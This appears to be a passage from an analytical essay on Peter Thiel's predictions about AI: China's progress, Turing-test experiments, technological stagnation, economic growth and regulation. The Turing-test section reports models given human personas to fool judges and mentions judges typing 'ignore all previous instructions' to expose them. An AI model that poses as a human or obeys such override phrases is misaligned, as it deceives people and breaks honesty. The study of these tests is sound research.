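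Events went against both arguments within months. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that roughly matched OpenAI's best public model of the time in mathematics and programming. It did so even though it avoided questions about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, as Chinese rules in effect require. Training a model to refuse certain topics evidently does little to weaken its skill at others. The censorship was also reversible, as the American company Perplexity showed within a month by publishing a version it had retrained to answer such questions.

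The party did not hold the industry back in the way Thiel had suggested either. Xi met DeepSeek's founder, Jack Ma and other business leaders in February 2025, and that August the government set a target of more than 70 per cent adoption for AI agents and devices by 2027. This policy better fits Thiel's other argument from the Cowen interview, about fast adoption.

China is still behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had taken an average of seven months to match the best American ones since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. At the end of 2026 the gap is still a matter of months, even though the US has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Thiel was right that the US leads, but his 2019 remark about copying was much more accurate than his doubts in 2024, and the copying has gone faster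 than it did with the bomb.

Thiel now talks about China as a close rival again. In September 2026 he repeated his complaint about the pope. According to Constantin (2026), in *Peter Thiel says Pope Leo's call to regulate AI helps China*, his reason was that Americans might listen to the pope but the Chinese Communist Party would not. That complaint makes little sense unless China is close enough to benefit from an American slowdown.

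## The Turing test, the internet comparison and technological stagnation

On Joe Rogan's podcast in August 2024, Thiel said that people had spent the 2010s debating two kinds of AI and that neither was the kind that arrived. He associated the first with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) is about machines far more capable than people. He associated the second with the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who wrote *AI Superpowers* (2018) and who, according to Thiel, saw AI as surveillance technology. In his view, both had missed that ChatGPT would pass the Turing test, an achievement he considered comparable in importance to the internet.

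This is a little unfair to Lee, whose book is mostly about how Chinese companies would turn existing AI into products. Some people did predict it, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who publicly bet in 2002 that a machine would pass a Turing test by 2029. Like Lee, Thiel missed it, and told Bill Kristol in 2016 that software that understands the meaning of words seemed very far away.

### Did ChatGPT pass?

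Turing started from a parlour game in which a judge exchanges only written messages with a man and a woman and tries to tell which is which, while the man pretends to be a woman. He then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the judge would be wrong as often. People often quote an easier standard, that a machine passes if it fools 30 per cent of judges after five minutes, but *Who are you?* (2026) notes that this figure comes from a separate prediction Turing made about the year 2000. Many researchers now ask whether judges do better than the 50 per cent they would get by guessing.

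The best evidence for Thiel's claim was three months old when he spoke to Rogan. In Jones and Bergen's *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), each judge chatted for five minutes with one hidden partner. Judges took GPT-4 for a human 54 per cent of the time, about what guessing would produce, compared with 22 per cent for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. But they recognised real people as human more often than GPT-4, 67 per cent of the time.

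It did much worse when judges could compare it with a person. Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025), in *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, let judges question GPT-4-Turbo and a human side by side for as long as they liked. In 37 games, only one judge mistook the model for the human. This may be partly because the researchers told the model to use formal language, whereas Jones and Bergen told theirs to use slang and make spelling mistakes.

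Jones and Bergen then ran the side-by-side test with 284 students and online workers. They posted the results in 2025 and published them as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). Some models were instructed to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture. The others were told little more than to convince the judge that they were human. The published version adds a repeat of the experiment with 205 new participants and 15-minute chats. Dolan (2026) reports the results of this repeat in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*.

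| Model | Persona? | Time limit | How often judges picked it as the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 5 minutes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 5 minutes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 5 minutes | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 5 minutes | 36% |
| ELIZA | No | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 5 minutes | 21% |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 15 minutes | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 15 minutes | 56% |
| ELIZA | No | 15 minutes | 17% |

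GPT-4o was the standard model in ChatGPT when Thiel made his claim in August 2024. Without a persona, it did no better on this test than a program from the 1960s, so ChatGPT as most people used it would have failed. Thiel's claim was premature, but it became true within a year for newer models with the right instructions.

A score of 73 per cent is odd because it means judges found the machine more convincing than the real person. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, argue that a machine can't be more human than a human, so any score above 50 per cent points to a badly run test. That seems too strong, since a model can learn what judges expect of people, and some people don't fit those expectations. But they are right that the set-up matters. In their own experiment, judges who chatted with a single partner for two minutes spotted an AI with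 a persona 44 per cent of the time. With five minutes, a human to compare it with and a bonus for the right answer, 71 per cent of judges spotted it. They used a very small model and only about 70 judges for this comparison, so the result is weak evidence about the best models. Still, Jones and Bergen's judges in the five-minute tests had no such bonus and may not have tried as hard.

Later tests with other formats suggest that people can still tell AI from humans some of the time. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people who compared an AI-written group discussion with a real one picked the real one 61 per cent of the time. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues put 17 people and 19 language models into small chat rooms, and the people sometimes mistook the models for humans.

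The largest of these experiments had 3,824 human participants. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, showed judges pairs of written answers to questions about short stories, one by a person and one by an AI. The judges did better than chance against GPT-5, but by a smaller margin than against GPT-4. A simple statistical model picked up differences that people mostly overlooked, using features such as typing errors and punctuation to identify GPT-5's answers with about 92 per cent accuracy. GPT-5 was also better than people at telling its own answers from human ones. Nobody could ask follow-up questions, so the experiment tested writing more than conversation.

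### What passing does not show

Turing meant the game as a test of whether machines can think, but most judges didn't use it that way. They made small talk in 61 per cent of Jones and Bergen's five-minute games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. They mostly gave writing style and the flow of the chat as reasons for their choices. The judges who did best typed nonsense or told their partner to ignore all previous instructions.

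The models also needed a person to tell them how to seem human. Bergen said of the test, "Increasingly, it's measuring humanlikeness," which he distinguished from intelligence in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. That matters for scams and fake accounts, because people can no longer be confident that a stranger online is a person.

Passing the Turing test matters much less for Thiel's comparison with the internet. To pass, a model has to hide most of its knowledge and make a few spelling mistakes, while companies pay for AI that uses its knowledge and avoids mistakes. If AI is as important as the internet, it must be because of its effect on the economy.

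### Atoms and bits

Thiel set out his stagnation thesis in "The End of the Future", a 2011 essay in *National Review*. His most literal example was top travel speed, which had risen for centuries with faster ships, trains, cars and planes until the supersonic airliner Concorde retired in 2003. He also wrote that grain yields had risen by 126 per cent between 1950 and 1980 but by only 47 per cent since. In *Zero to One* he added that smartphones distract people from how "strangely old" their surroundings are.

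He also argued that if technology had improved greatly, most people should have become much richer, yet typical American wages had grown very little since 1973. This argument is weaker, because wages also depend on who receives the gains. US output per person has more than doubled since 1973, but much of that growth went to people who were already well paid.

The main objection is that progress in atoms never stopped. The age-adjusted death rate from heart disease in the US has fallen by about two thirds since 1970. The price of solar panels fell by roughly 90 per cent in the 2010s alone. SpaceX, which Thiel's investment firm backed early, lands and reuses its rockets. Software helped with much of this, so bits and atoms are less separate than he suggests.

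These examples show that Thiel exaggerated, but they don't refute the claim that progress slowed. Economists estimate technological progress from the growth in output that extra workers and machines can't explain. In the US, that growth has been only about half as fast since 1973 as in the quarter century before, even though it includes any gains from heart drugs and solar panels.

### As big as the internet?

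In June 2025, Ross Douthat of *The New York Times* asked Thiel how much AI would change this. Thiel answered that it was more than a "nothing burger" and less than a total transformation of society. His placeholder estimate was that AI would be about as big as the internet in the late 1990s, which he thought had added perhaps one percentage point a year to economic growth for 10 to 15 years. He wasn't sure this would be enough to end the stagnation.

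One extra percentage point of growth a year makes an economy 10.5 per cent larger after 10 years (1.01 multiplied by itself ten times is 1.105) and 16.1 per cent larger after 15. In an economy of about $30 trillion, roughly the size of the US in 2025, that is $3 trillion to $5 trillion of extra annual output.

Thiel's figure for the internet is reasonable, if a little generous. Output per hour in American businesses grew by about 1.5 per cent a year from the mid-1970s to 1995, by nearly 3 per cent a year for the next decade, and by about 1.5 per cent again until 2019. The boom therefore added slightly more than Thiel's one point a year, but it lasted about 10 years, not 15. Faster chips and better management also contributed, so the internet accounts for only part of the gain.

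One point a year is in the middle of a very wide range of forecasts for AI. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise US output by about 1 per cent in total over ten years. Some AI researchers expect the economy to grow by 20 per cent or more each year once machines can do most work.

Thiel's estimate is also more optimistic than he makes it sound. Adding one percentage point to the usual 1.5 per cent growth gives 2.5 per cent, close to the roughly 2.8 per cent of the postwar boom. By that measure, AI would end most of the slowdown for a decade. He still complains that growth from a single technology is unbalanced, and he told Douthat that he would also like people to go to Mars and to have a cure for dementia.

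The growth figures so far fit his forecast but only weakly support it. Output per hour rose by between 2 and 3 per cent in 2025, faster than the average from 2005 to 2019. But it had risen about as fast in 2024, when few companies made much use of AI. Even in September 2025, only about one US company in ten told the Census Bureau that it used AI to produce goods or services.

US output grew by about 2 per cent in 2025, and much of that came from building AI rather than using it. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for 92 per cent of US growth in the first half of the year. That overstates the effect, because the US imports many of the machines and imports don't count towards its output. The building boom continued in 2026, so it is also hard to tell from that year's growth how much using AI contributed. The internet's contribution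 became clear only after several years of data, and the same will probably be true of AI's.

### Is intelligence what is missing?

Thiel also doubted the assumption, common in Silicon Valley, that enough intelligence would solve the remaining problems in science. He told Douthat he suspected that the world already had plenty of clever people and that something else was holding them back, such as a culture that doesn't tolerate unorthodox ones.

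Suppose, for example, that a new drug takes ten years to develop, two for design and eight for trials and approval. An AI that designs drugs ten times as fast would cut the total to 8.2 years, a saving of only 18 per cent. Even if design took no time at all, the saving would be only 20 per cent.

But intelligence could improve more than speed. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If better design cut that to eight in ten, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs, without any change in the rules. Progress in some fields also appears to have required more and more brainpower. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that keeping up the pace of improvement in computer chips took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If a shortage of research effort is slowing a field down, cheap artificial researchers would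 speed it up.

AI has already produced measurable gains in the world of atoms:

- **Weather:** Price and colleagues (2024) found that GenCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, beat the leading European forecasting system on 97 per cent of the measures they checked.
- **Cancer screening:** In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, Hernström and colleagues (2025) found that radiologists who used AI detected 29 per cent more breast cancers with 44 per cent less reading work.
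- **New drugs:** The company Insilico Medicine used AI to design a drug for a fatal lung disease. In a 2025 trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained about 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost about 20.

The first two improved on what hospitals and forecasters already did, and both groups could adopt the new tools quickly. The drug is closer to what Thiel wants, but it still needs larger trials, which AI can't shorten much. AI's most impressive results are still in mathematics and software, where work doesn't have to wait for patients or regulators.

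The researchers Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan disagree with Thiel about regulation but have a similar view of the bottleneck. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of its effects will depend on how fast people and organisations change. They also see a growing gap between tasks where a computer can check the answer and more open-ended ones. They want to reform institutions and make society more resilient, while Thiel mostly wants institutions to interfere less.

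### Would fear stop AI?

Thiel told Rogan that AI would be outlawed or regulated, a forecast that follows from his explanation of stagnation. In *Thiel on AI & Racing with China*, he says that people became afraid of technology after the atomic bomb and that regulators have been very effective at stopping things. Computers escaped this because they were "mostly inert" and what happened on the internet usually stayed there. He expected governments to treat AI more like a dangerous drug than a video game once it affected the physical world. He disliked the people who warn about AI, but he thought they were winning the argument.

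His precedent was nuclear power. In 1974 India tested a bomb, after other countries had helped it with civilian reactors. According to Thiel, this left the US with two bad options: keep reactors to itself, or accept a world government that controlled them all. The US chose instead to regulate nuclear power until new plants became too expensive. He granted that the resulting stagnation may have been "partially protective", since a world with faster progress might have blown itself up.

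India's nuclear test is a poor explanation for the slowdown in American reactor building. Orders peaked in 1973, the year before the test, and then fell as building costs rose and demand for electricity slowed. Fear and regulation did raise costs in the US, but other countries avoided the slowdown, and France built most of its reactors after the test.

Thiel made the argument in religious terms in four private lectures in San Francisco in September and October 2025. According to recordings obtained by *The Washington Post* and *The Guardian*, he said that the Antichrist of the 21st century would be someone who wants to stop all science, and he portrayed AI's critics as the Antichrist's servants. He named the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, which Thiel once helped fund.

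Without the theology, the argument is that frightened people will accept almost any rule that promises safety. If only one country limits AI, its rivals will go ahead, so an effective limit has to be global. To enforce it, someone would have to monitor every large computer in the world and overrule any government that refused. An authority that strong could become a tyranny, and nobody could escape to another country or count on a rival state to defeat it.

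Thiel's argument is weak where it moves from global rules to a global government. Almost every country has joined the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out nearly all the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and each government enforces it at home. Many rules also don't need to be global. The US drug regulator, which Thiel uses as an example, slows down drugs in America without governing other countries.

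Thiel's argument is stronger against the strictest proposals. Yudkowsky wants a worldwide halt to the development of more capable AI and believes that a single violation could kill everyone, so a treaty that a few countries break, as North Korea did with the ban on spreading nuclear weapons, wouldn't be enough for him. The more dangerous a single violation is, the more intrusive enforcement has to be. This hardly applies to safety audits or disclosure rules for companies.

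Thiel was right about the public mood. In an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, 64 per cent of US adults said AI was developing too fast, and 8 per cent said too slowly. So far, he has been mostly wrong about how governments would respond to that fear. No major country has outlawed AI. The European Union and some US states have passed binding rules, but the main US federal measures of late 2026 are voluntary. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. President Trump told foreign leaders in November that the US opposed "any form of robust regulation".

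Thiel may have softened his view of stagnation by September 2026. The German publisher Axel Springer gave him its annual award in Berlin that month, as Grimberg (2026) describes in *Deutschland, ein Springer-Märchen*. In an interview the same month with Mathias Döpfner, the company's head, Thiel reportedly said that he had changed his mind "to some extent" because people now argued about whether AI was moving too fast. The wording comes from an AI-assisted summary, so it deserves little weight until someone checks it against a recording. Even if it is accurate, the concession is small, because Thiel had always made an exception for computers and reportedly still thought that progress in the world of atoms had slowed since the 1970s.
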